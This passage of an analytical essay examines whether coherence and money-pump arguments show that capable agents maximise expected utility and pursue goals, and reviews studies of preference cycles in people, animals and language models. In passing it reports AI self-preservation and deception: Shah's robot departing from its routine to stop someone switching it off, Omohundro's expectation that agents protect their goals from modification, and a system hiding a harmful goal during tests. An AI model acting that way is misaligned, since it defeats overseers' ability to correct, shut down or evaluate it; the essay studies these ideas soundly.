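2. Highly capable agents don't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So highly capable agents act as expected utility maximisers.
4. Expected utility maximisers pursue goals.
5. So highly capable agents pursue goals.

Omohundro's paper starts with systems that already seek goals, so its argument doesn't depend on the last two steps. Those steps matter to anyone who wants to infer goals from capability alone.

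### Is there a theorem behind it?

Thornley reviews the results that people usually cite for the first step. He argues that no theorem supports it, because none states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.

| Result | What it shows | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms maximises expected utility, and vice versa | Doesn't mention dominated strategies |
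| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results from other sets of axioms | Don't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Mentions neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
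| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose you can bet $1 on either side of a coin, a winning bet returns $3, and every dollar has the same utility for you.

| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | +2 | −1 |
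| Bet on tails | −1 | +2 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 |

Each bet does worse than staying out if the coin lands the wrong way. But if you toss a second, fair coin to decide which bet to make, you gain 50 cents on average whichever way the first coin lands, so that policy dominates staying out. Staying out also can't maximise expected utility, whatever probability p you give to heads. The two bets have expected values of 3p − 1 and 2 − 3p dollars, which add up to 1, so at least one of them is worth 50 cents or more.

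So if you avoid dominated policies, you act as if heads had some definite probability. But assigning a utility to every result in the table already assumes complete and transitive preferences. The theorem describes how someone with such preferences handles uncertainty, but it doesn't establish whether a capable agent will have them.

Omohundro tried in 2007 to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses alone. Thornley finds that Omohundro overlooks completeness, treats preferences without cycles as if they were transitive, and bases his treatment of risk on a 1987 paper that assumes every axiom except independence.

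Some readers thought Thornley's title, *There are no coherence theorems*, was unfair because every theorem has assumptions, and nobody denies that there are impossibility theorems about voting on those grounds. Thornley answered that he was using the term as earlier writers had. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the mistake was mostly harmless, because adding "if the agent has complete and transitive preferences" makes the claim true. Thornley replied, rightly it seems, that these two conditions are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

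Shah also offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent can state how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, with a negative sum if it would need compensation. Suppose also that no round trip adds up to a positive payment. Then the agent's preferences can't be cyclic. For example, if it would pay $3 to move from A to B and $2 to move from B to C, it must demand at least $5 to go from C back to A. Thornley accepts the proof, but it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The theorem also assumes complete preferences, because the agent can put a price on every move.

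Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing argument for completeness. He wrote that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction suits the trader, and the agent has no reason to object. Thornley replies that an agent can protect itself as Jane did, by never settling for something worse than an option it has turned down. Yudkowsky also challenged Thornley to name something that steers the future powerfully without being an expected utility maximiser or pursuing dominated strategies. Jane's policy suggests how such an agent might choose, but it isn't a working example.

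The first step therefore depends on money-pump arguments, which are fairly strong against cyclic preferences and weaker against incomplete ones. So we have more reason to expect capable agents to avoid cyclic preferences than to maximise expected utility.

### Possible losses and actual losses

A money pump shows that an agent would lose something in some possible situation. Gustafsson can ignore how likely that situation is, because he holds that rationality doesn't depend on luck, but anyone predicting how agents will behave has to consider it. A job candidate who never meets the dean can keep his cyclic preferences all his life without losing money. Highly capable agents will plausibly avoid large losses in the situations they actually face, but the argument works only if they are safe from loss in every situation they could face.

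*AI prediction case study 5 Omohundro's AI drives* makes a related objection. It accepts that agents who don't maximise expected utility are exploitable, which Thornley disputes, but denies that this will drive an AI system to become an expected utility maximiser. The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded in 2023 that the need to avoid exploitation doesn't establish that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility.

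Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He adds that if a very powerful system still had circular preferences somewhere, people might not be clever enough to notice, so it would look consistent to them. This claim is more modest and more believable, and it implies that we shouldn't count on outwitting such a system, even if a still more capable trader could exploit flaws in its preferences.

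### The robot that only twitches

Suppose a capable agent does maximise expected utility. Shah argued that this still wouldn't tell us whether it pursues goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. His example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

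The robot gets full marks at every moment by twitching exactly as it does. But if the marks add up over time, it might do better by breaking its routine once to stop someone switching it off, then twitching for longer. We can rule this out by changing the definition so that the robot scores 0 forever after a single departure.

The money-pump argument doesn't work against an agent that cares about whole histories, because any sequence of trades that returns the agent to where it started could be one it wanted. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped her for two fares and left her where she began, but she wanted to spend some time in Paris and come back.

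Some readers worried that even a twitching robot could be dangerous, since it might gather spare parts to keep twitching. Shah replied that his robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors. It isn't trying to twitch, so it wouldn't repair itself if it broke down. We made up the utility function afterwards to fit what the robot did, much as we could use unlimited labels to make any of Maurice's holiday choices consistent.

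*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts all this but argues that an agent will seem goal-directed whenever it is *useful* to model it as an expected utility maximiser. To write down the robot's utility function, we must already know every twitch, so the function predicts nothing. For a strong chess program, "it prefers to win" is a short description that lets us predict the result of a game even when we can't predict a single move. This is a better account of goal-directedness, and it fits the usual view that outcomes explain and predict what a goal-directed agent does. But it means that an agent is goal-directed when a few outcomes predict its behaviour, so the mere existence of a utility function isn't enough.

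### What changes if only final outcomes count?

If an agent's utility depends only on how things end up, consistency has real content again. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, shows how in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). In his toy game, a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn she can:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
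- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

A move that would take her below 0 or above 99 does nothing. Only her final number earns points, and the rules may assign any score to any number.

To play well, she can keep a table of the best score still within reach from each number on each turn. If every number earns its own value in points, then 97 is worth 99 with one turn left, because she can add 2. Entries for neighbouring turns have to fit together. From 23, the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so

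V(23, five turns left) = the largest of V(23), V(25), V(22) and V(70) with four turns left.

Suppose those four entries are 60, 75, 58 and 80. Then the entry for 23 must be 80, and if her table has 90, it contains a mistake. We can see this from five entries without knowing which final numbers earn points. Wentworth uses "coherence" to mean this kind of consistency between entries, and its conditions come from the rules of the game, whatever the player's goal.

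A wrong entry doesn't always lead to a wrong move, since she only needs to rank the options correctly. Wentworth therefore also looks at choices directly. Suppose an agent with one move left would swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie, depending on which it holds, even though it could keep what it has. These choices form a cycle, so a utility function over final outcomes fits them only if it gives all three foods the same utility, and an agent with that utility function isn't pursuing any of them.

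The agent could keep or swap each food, which makes eight possible patterns of behaviour. As with Maurice's holidays, a strict ranking of the final foods excludes the two patterns that are cycles. A utility function over histories fits all eight, because it can reward "had a cookie, took a carrot" without rewarding carrots in general. The restriction to final outcomes excludes a larger share of patterns as the number of foods grows. With four foods and a choice between every pair, only 24 of 64 patterns fit a strict ranking, and with five foods only 120 of 1,024 do.

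Even so, the restriction allows some behavior that looks like going in circles. An agent that wants to end up with a pizza and has many free swaps left can go round several times and still get the pizza. Going round conflicts with its goal only if each swap uses up something it needs, such as money, energy or one of its last turns.

The restriction also excludes aims that seem sensible. A pilgrim who wants to walk to a shrine isn't satisfied if a bus takes her there, even though she ends up in the same place. A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also to act honourably along the way. Bob clearly has a goal, but he cares about more than the final state of his bank account.

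### Which comes first, the goal or the consistency?

We still need a reason to think that a capable agent cares mainly about outcomes. Shah thinks that anyone who assumes this has already assumed that the agent is goal-directed. On his view, the theorems describe how an agent with goals should choose, but they don't show that a capable agent will have goals.

One of Yudkowsky's examples supports Shah here. Robert runs a hospital and has $100 million to spend. He can buy a liver transplant that saves one child for $1 million, or dialysis machines that save three people each for $100,000. If he pays for the transplant but turns down ten machines, he could have saved 29 more lives with the same money. To save as many people as possible, he must therefore spend as if each life had a consistent price, at least among options small enough to fit his budget. He may never think of a price, and his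 choices may fit a price of $510,000 per life just as well as $590,000. But the argument works only because Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that logic alone doesn't prove he must want this.

Yudkowsky has since replied to Shah that training provides a constraint that the theorems leave out. An agent could logically prefer one particular history of pointless trades, but training on results would remove that preference. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system according to how its attempts turn out, so strategies that go in circles score badly. Evolution has selected animals in a similar way.

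This is a good reason not to expect twitching robots from that kind of training, but it also changes the argument. The conclusion that capable agents will pursue goals now depends on how developers train them and on whether rewarding a system for results makes it care about results. These are empirical claims that could be false, and developers could train systems in other ways. One way to make the revised argument precise is to treat two histories as the same outcome unless something that shapes the agent, such as its training, would reward them differently. No training process is likely to reward one random series of twitches over another, so this rule excludes the robot's special utility function. It resembles Broome's rule for Maurice's holidays, but it distinguishes outcomes by the differences that training rewards instead of the differences worth caring about.

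### People have goals without consistent preferences

People and governments can pursue goals without having consistent preferences. Someone can make Allais's inconsistent choices, ask a higher price for the gamble she likes less, and change her mind every morning about getting up when her alarm rings, yet still become a surgeon. Governments can plan and fight wars even if their members' votes might produce cyclic majority preferences on some questions.

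The human example contradicts the claim that highly capable agents avoid dominated strategies, if people count as highly capable. Defenders can answer that they mean systems far more capable than people, in which case the example doesn't settle whether the claim is true. If anything, the example supports the claim that breaking the axioms leads to dominated strategies, since experimenters did take money from people whose prices contradicted their choices. It doesn't bear on the claim that expected utility maximisers pursue goals, because people aren't expected utility maximisers.

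People are a clear counterexample to the converse of the fourth step, the claim that *only* expected utility maximisers pursue goals. The coherence argument doesn't use this claim, but some of its defenders do, to conclude that expected utility theory is the right model for dangerous AI. The claim would also support the reassuring conclusion that a system with inconsistent preferences couldn't pursue a harmful goal. Thornley rejects the coherence argument but warns that agents who don't maximise expected utility can still be dangerous.

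Defenders can reply that people succeed where their preferences are consistent enough for the task. The surgeon may have cyclic preferences about lunch, but she doesn't keep enrolling in medical school and dropping out. A general who sends a regiment to a ridge at dawn, recalls it at noon and sends it back in the evening will tire the troops without securing the ridge. On this view, the need for consistency comes from the task, and longer and more complicated tasks require more of it. People's cyclic preferences about gambles persist because little depends on them.

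This reply has a lot of truth in it, but it weakens the original conclusion, because an agent can have consistent preferences about one project without having a single utility function that covers everything it does. The reply can also become circular if we decide that preferences were "locally consistent" only after seeing that a project succeeded. To avoid this, we should use it to predict failure, for example that people who keep changing their ranking of careers will get less far in any of them.

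People can also reach goals when their preferences about those goals aren't stable. The customers with Christmas savings accounts wanted to save in January and would have liked to spend the money by June, but they still had it in November. The bank's rules kept them from spending it, as consistent preferences would have. Similarly, an AI system's instructions, its records or the other programs around it could keep a project on course while the system's own choices vary.

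### A pressure towards consistency

Grace defends a weaker conclusion. She agrees with Shah that any behaviour is compatible with maximising some utility function, but thinks he has shown only what is possible, when we want to know what is likely. She also thinks that an agent can look consistent from outside while being in conflict inside. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one chatting happily and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to behave differently once the argument is over.

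Her main example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is worse than the $5 one. The program might have wanted this series of purchases. But suppose its choices come from three preferences, for the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, which it weights differently in different comparisons. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

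Grace describes three ways such waste could make agents more consistent. An agent might revise its own preferences, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to more consistent competitors. Competition can do this even if nobody cares about consistency. For example, a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market might not care about ending up rich, but would love to see a share price of 666. They would leave easy profits for other players and soon run out of pretend money, and the players who wanted profits would then set the prices.

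Grace expects that agents who become more consistent will usually also become more goal-directed. A company wastes effort reversing earlier decisions if it replaces its chief executive every few weeks and each new one has different plans. It would get further with any one of those plans if it kept the executive who made it. Grace also expects agents' preferences to stay close to where they started as they become more consistent. An agent that trades a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated goal.

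In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace lists what must be true before this pressure leads an agent to make its preferences consistent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to be worth the trouble. The prospect of loss must also motivate the agent to become consistent, which isn't guaranteed. An agent that approves of every trade in a money pump could conclude that losing the money was fine, since it was only the sum of several good trades.

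She accepts that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She adds that this is poor evidence about AI, because the strength of the pressure depends on how difficult reform is, and engineers may be able to change a program far more easily than evolution can change a brain.

### Which preferences would the agent end up with?

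Even a strong pressure towards consistency doesn't determine what a consistent agent will want. The job candidate of 1955 preferred the full professorship to the associate one, the associate one to the assistant one, and the assistant one to the full one. He can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences, and his first choice will depend on which one he reverses.

| Preference he reverses | New ranking | Job he takes |
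|---|---|---|
| C over A | A ≻ B ≻ C | Full professor, $5,000 |
| A over B | B ≻ C ≻ A | Associate professor, $5,500 |
| B over C | C ≻ A ≻ B | Assistant professor, $6,000 |

Each repair changes one preference, and each leads to a different job. He could reverse the weakest of his preferences, if he can compare their strengths. He could also become indifferent between the three contracts, which would protect him from the dean but leave him with less of a goal than before. Grace notes that there may be no well-defined right way to correct inconsistent preferences, and that what an agent does will depend on its design. It may also depend on chance, since an agent that always revises the preference behind its latest loss will end up with a ranking that depends on who happened to trade with it.

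Her example of the red and blue balls is easier than a cycle, which has no middle to settle on. The agent's prices vary within a range, so a figure somewhere in the middle is a natural compromise.

Preferences that reverse over time are no easier to settle. If the woman who refused pain relief had been able to edit her own preferences during pregnancy, she might have made sure that she would never want it. She might instead have removed her wish to go without it if she had only gained this ability in labour. Either change would have given her one ranking for the whole period. Omohundro expects systems with clear goals to protect those goals from modification, so an agent whose preferences alternate like hers could permanently keep whichever ranking it held when it learned to edit itself.

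## Do more capable agents choose more consistently?

If the coherence argument is right, agents will choose more consistently as they become more capable. Nobody can test this yet on systems far more capable than people. But economists have compared people with different levels of education and wealth, biologists have looked for cyclic preferences in animals whose survival depends on choosing food well, and AI researchers have compared small language models with large ones.

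### Consistency and wealth in Dutch households

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran a large experiment with members of a Dutch household panel. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue and a red account, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. A computer drew the budget for each decision at random, so the relative price of the two colours kept changing.

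Suppose Anna has 100 points to spend in each of two rounds.

| Round | Price of blue | Price of red | Anna's choice | Cost | Cost of her choice in the other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 blue, 40 red | 100 | 65 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 45 blue, 10 red | 100 | 80 |

Like the shopper with the apples and pears, Anna contradicts herself, because she could have afforded either choice in both rounds. The economist Sydney Afriat's consistency index measures how far we would have to shrink her budgets on paper to remove the contradiction. With slightly less than 80 points in round 2, she couldn't have afforded 20 blue and 40 red. Her choice in that round would then no longer show that she preferred it to that combination, so it wouldn't conflict with round 1. Her index is therefore 0.80. Someone whose choices never conflict has an index of 1.

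In the 2011 version of the paper, Choi and colleagues report that scores were higher among people with more education or income, among men than women, and among younger people than older people. After controlling for income, education and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This figure hardly changed when they also controlled for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results.

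The link with wealth fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that inconsistency made people poorer. Inconsistent grocery shoppers would have lost little even to a trader who exploited them. It seems more likely that something else, such as being careful with numbers, improves both a person's score and their savings.

A high score doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Someone who puts everything in the blue account every time gets a perfect 1, because he chooses as if he wanted only blue tokens. In round 2 he would take 50 blue tokens when he could have had 100 red ones with the same chance of a payout.

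We also can't learn much about cycles from the index. With only two goods, any longer chain of contradictory choices contains a direct contradiction between two budgets, like Anna's. A careless click or a change of mind could produce such a contradiction. So older participants' lower scores don't show that they were more likely to have cyclic preferences.

### Foraging animals

The biologist Sharoni Shafir reported in 1994 that some honeybees chose intransitively between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. In 2001 Thomas Waite offered grey jays raisins at different distances inside a tube. The jays preferred one raisin to two that were further in, and two to three that were further in still, but they didn't prefer one raisin to three.

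These results seem to count against the idea that competition removes cycles, because natural selection should work against animals that choose food badly. But in 2007 Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that an animal can choose intransitively and still maximise its fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing), because its options affect its future state as well as what it eats now.

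A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. A bird finds two of three possible piles of berries. It eats one pile in the morning and returns for the other in the afternoon, if it is still there. Pile A has one berry and a 70% chance of disappearing by the afternoon, B has two berries and a 50% chance, and C has three berries and a 10% chance. The bird's chance of surviving the night is 0% if it has eaten one berry, 20% with two, 80% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

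| Piles found | Survival if it eats the first pile first | Survival if it eats the second pile first | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 38% | A |
| B and C | 92% | 90% | B |
| C and A | 83% | 81% | C |

In the first row, if the bird starts with A, it has a 50% chance of finding B later, which would give it three berries and an 80% chance of survival. Its overall chance of survival is therefore 40%. If it starts with B, it has a 30% chance of finding A later, which would also give it an 80% chance of survival, and a 70% chance of having only two berries, which would give it a 20% chance. Its overall chance is then 24% + 14% = 38%.

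A researcher who records only which pile the bird eats first will see a cycle. The cycle disappears once we include the bird's later state, because the bird is choosing between "A now and perhaps B later" and "B now and perhaps A later". All six plans of this kind can be ranked by the bird's chance of survival, from 92% to 38%.

Survival gives an independent reason for the ranking, so labelling each option with its alternative isn't an empty trick here. If this explanation is right, the bird should choose the larger pile every time when the researcher always removes the pile it doesn't choose.

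So intransitive choices can be a sign of competence, but the bees and jays may not have chosen intransitively for this reason. Shafir took his result as evidence that bees compare flowers with each other instead of giving each flower its own value, which is closer to Tversky's explanation of cycles in people. Intransitive animals may also be unusual. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which animals' choices were consistent with transitivity when the researchers used suitable models of random variation.

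### Fewer cycles in larger language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its "preferences" are patterns in its answers, which researchers can measure without assuming that it wants anything. Researchers use words such as "consistent" and "coherent" to mean at least three things: having few cycles in stated preferences, giving the same answers when the wording or order of a question changes, and pursuing one goal steadily through a long task.

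Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied cycles in the preferences of 23 models released in 2024 or earlier. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $10 or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two events at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to answer only with the letter of the one it preferred. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the positions of the two events and combined the answers.

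Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles among sets of three events became much rarer as models' scores rose on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. A single set of utility numbers also predicted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers. When the options included gambles, the larger models' utilities for the gambles were closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes.

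The low rate of cycles is partly due to the choice of options. A model that merely recognises an asteroid strike as bad and $10 as mildly good will avoid many cycles. Tversky had to design gambles specially to find cycles in people, and Mazeika and colleagues weren't trying to design options that would reveal cycles in models.

Even so, later results are similar. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences rarely formed cycles, with a transitivity index of 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B, a fairly small model, and 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. The models did worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not change how an agent chooses between the existing ones.

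On one measure, larger models seemed to become less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one badly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. Hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse as time passes, as they did for the woman in labour.

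However, this experiment doesn't show that the models would reverse their preferences. To find that out, researchers would have to ask a model about the same two payments again when the earlier one was due. The models may also have picked up the pattern from what people write about money.

### The order of the options

Changing the order of the options can change a model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to choose whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. These order effects became rarer as models grew, but they didn't disappear.

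If a model answers "A" whichever event is listed first, averaging the two orders gives each event 50%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. In support, they found that utilities fitted the answers much better when they averaged the two orders.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each ranked the events similarly after changes to the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels. This is good evidence that the two models' rankings are stable, at least when averaged over many answers.

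But averaging can also remove real cycles. Suppose a model sees the same three options in two orders.

| Choice | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B over C | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C over A | 60% | 30% | 45% |

In the first order, the model's majority choices form a cycle. Averaging across orders removes the cycle, because the model then chooses A over C 55% of the time. The averages describe the model's overall tendency, but someone who asks the question once sees its choice in only one order.

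Wasson and colleagues found this problem in five models: GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They gave each model pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or not causing physical harm, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven principles at six levels of severity. The researchers tested each level in two orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first word, so they didn't need to ask repeatedly.

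The majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles in 36 of the 60 sets, whereas coin tosses would produce a ranking of seven options only about once in 416 attempts. But when Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model at each level of severity, reversing the order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level, Grok judged physical harm the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

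Averaging each model's 12 sets made four of the five models appear to have a single transitive ranking. For three of these four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

These results conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to. Seven principles form 35 sets of three, and a cycle in any one of them rules out a ranking of all seven. Even if only 1% of the sets of three were cyclic, up to 35% of the sets of seven could have no ranking. The moral choices were also more evenly balanced than a choice between $10 and an asteroid. Wasson and colleagues didn't let the models reason before answering, so the results may understate how consistent the same models can be when they do.

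### One ranking, several or none

Language models learn from text by millions of people who disagree, so a model might switch between several consistent rankings, like the adviser choosing where to meet her student. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven models that anyone can download. The models compared pairs drawn from 50 items in each of four areas, choosing which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger, and which isotope (a form of a chemical element) took longer to decay.

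The researchers used a demanding condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. All seven models broke this condition more often than noise around a single ranking should produce, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

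The test assumes that random variation affects every item equally. Without that assumption, choices based on a single ranking can break the condition. Suppose the value a model assigns to joke A varies widely but is slightly higher on average than the fairly steady values it assigns to B and C. It might choose A over B 54% of the time, A over C 58% of the time, and B over C nearly always. The ranking A, B, C fits every majority, but the condition fails because A beats C much less often than B does. The utility model in *Utility Engineering* allows this kind of uneven variation, so failing the test doesn't rule that model out. A majority cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence against a single ranking, though it is only one of 19,600 sets of three.

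Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that allows several rankings, each with its own noise. It often predicted the answers better with more than one ranking. The effective number of rankings didn't consistently fall as the language models got larger. For Gemma 4 31B, one of the largest they tested, it was one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes. For OLMo 3 7B, the smallest, it was one for the isotopes but nearly five for the cities, although city populations are a matter of fact.

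Wasson and colleagues found less support for switching. They tested whether a mixture of transitive rankings could produce each of the 60 sets of probabilities they recorded, and only 13 sets passed. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues considered would pass this test. The two studies used different models and questions, so both could be right about their own data. Wasson and colleagues also required an exact fit, but a mixture can predict answers better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly. So far, switching between rankings seems to explain some, but not all, of the inconsistency.

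### Are the mistakes of larger models more erratic?

Few cycles in one-line answers don't guarantee that a model will stick to a goal over hundreds of steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached this question by looking at mistakes. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal should keep making the same mistake, whereas a model without a steady goal should make different mistakes each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

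error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Models released by 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, attempted science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. For the same question, it was also higher among longer answers than among shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

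The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, whose models have up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

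Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that their measure doesn't support this, because it is the share of error due to variance and ignores the size of the error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger model has 10 and 20. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, even though the variance halves. RobertM also points out that a rock is perfectly coherent by this measure. His complaint that the paper assumes away deception matters too, because a system that hid a harmful goal during tests could give correct answers and leave no errors to analyse.

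A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the main experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion, because it sorts questions by how long the models reasoned. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this also sorts them by difficulty. Comparing long and short answers to the same question solves much of this problem, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic mistakes, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

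The critics are right about the measure, but the experiments show that the remaining mistakes on hard tasks are often unsystematic. A possible remedy is to average several answers. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is harder when a system acts in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt and start another.

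### Do the three kinds of consistency rise together?

Models with fewer cycles also seem to give more stable answers, though the two are not closely linked. In the 2025 study, larger models had fewer cycles and weaker order effects. Among the five models in the moral experiment, GPT-5.2 fitted a single ranking most often, in ten of its 12 sets, and changed least when the order was reversed. DeepSeek came second on both counts. But reversing the order still changed GPT-5.2's ranking or cycles at half the levels of severity. Models seem to be less stable than they are transitive, and five models are too few to say how strongly stability and transitivity are related.

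Models have also become much better at long tasks. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* asks how anyone could think that AI is becoming less coherent when companies compete to do well on such tasks in tests by METR, a research organisation. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most its tasks can reliably measure.

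This is compatible with the results on erratic mistakes. A model can fail less often on long tasks while a larger share of its remaining failures are unsystematic, as with the larger model in the example above. METR's figures also reflect more than how steadily a model pursues a goal. A model may complete longer tasks because it knows more or notices its errors sooner, even if it goes off course as often as before.

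The preferences a model states when asked to answer A or B are only a rough guide to what it does in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility just over 60% of the time. This share rose with scale, which suggests that stated preferences predict freer choices better in larger models. The researchers also placed their usual questions inside long programming logs and found that the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. Those preferences were stable in a distracting context, but the models didn't have to act on them during a task.

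None of these studies measured all three kinds of consistency in the same models, so we don't know whether a model with fewer cycles is also better at sticking to a goal. A model could easily improve at one without improving at the other, because it can answer separate questions without remembering its earlier choices, but to repair a large program it has to keep its 200th step consistent with its first.

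The fall in cycles fits the coherence argument, but it may have a different cause. The argument assumes that agents lose something by being inconsistent, but the models that compared kayaks with asteroids lost nothing if their answers formed a cycle. Larger models may have had fewer cycles because they understood the descriptions better and so answered less randomly. To test the argument more directly, researchers could train some models on trades in which cycles use up something that the training rewards, and others on similar trades in which cycles use up nothing. If avoiding losses is what makes agents consistent, cycles should disappear sooner in the first group.

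## Which models of choice can do without transitivity?

A person with cyclic preferences has no single ranking of her options. Treating the cycle as a mistake is hard to defend if she has thought about it and stands by it. Several models of choice drop transitivity or keep only part of it. Each lacks something that a single ranking provides, such as a best option, a firm prediction or a judgment about what would make her better off.

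### Numbers for pairs of options

A cycle rules out a utility function because a utility function gives each option only one number. The economist Wayne Shafer showed in 1974 that numbers can still represent intransitive preferences if they are assigned to pairs of options. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) applies his idea to shoppers. Here φ(x, y) is how strongly a shopper prefers x to y, and it is negative if she prefers y. Swapping the options changes only the sign, so φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x), a property called skew symmetry.

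Ordinary utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The numbers round a circle of three options then add up to zero:

[u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(C) − u(A)] = 0.

They therefore can't all be positive, which is what a cycle requires. If φ need not come from a utility function, they can.

The mathematician Germain Kreweras had already described a version for lotteries in 1961, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later developed it into a full theory. To compare two lotteries p and q, imagine drawing one result from each independently. The strength of preference for p over q is the average of φ over all the pairs of results that could come up:

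φ(p, q) = the sum of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y) over all x and y.

The theory is called skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility because φ is linear in the probabilities of each lottery. Brandl and Brandt (2017) point out in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that it coincides with regret theory for independent gambles.

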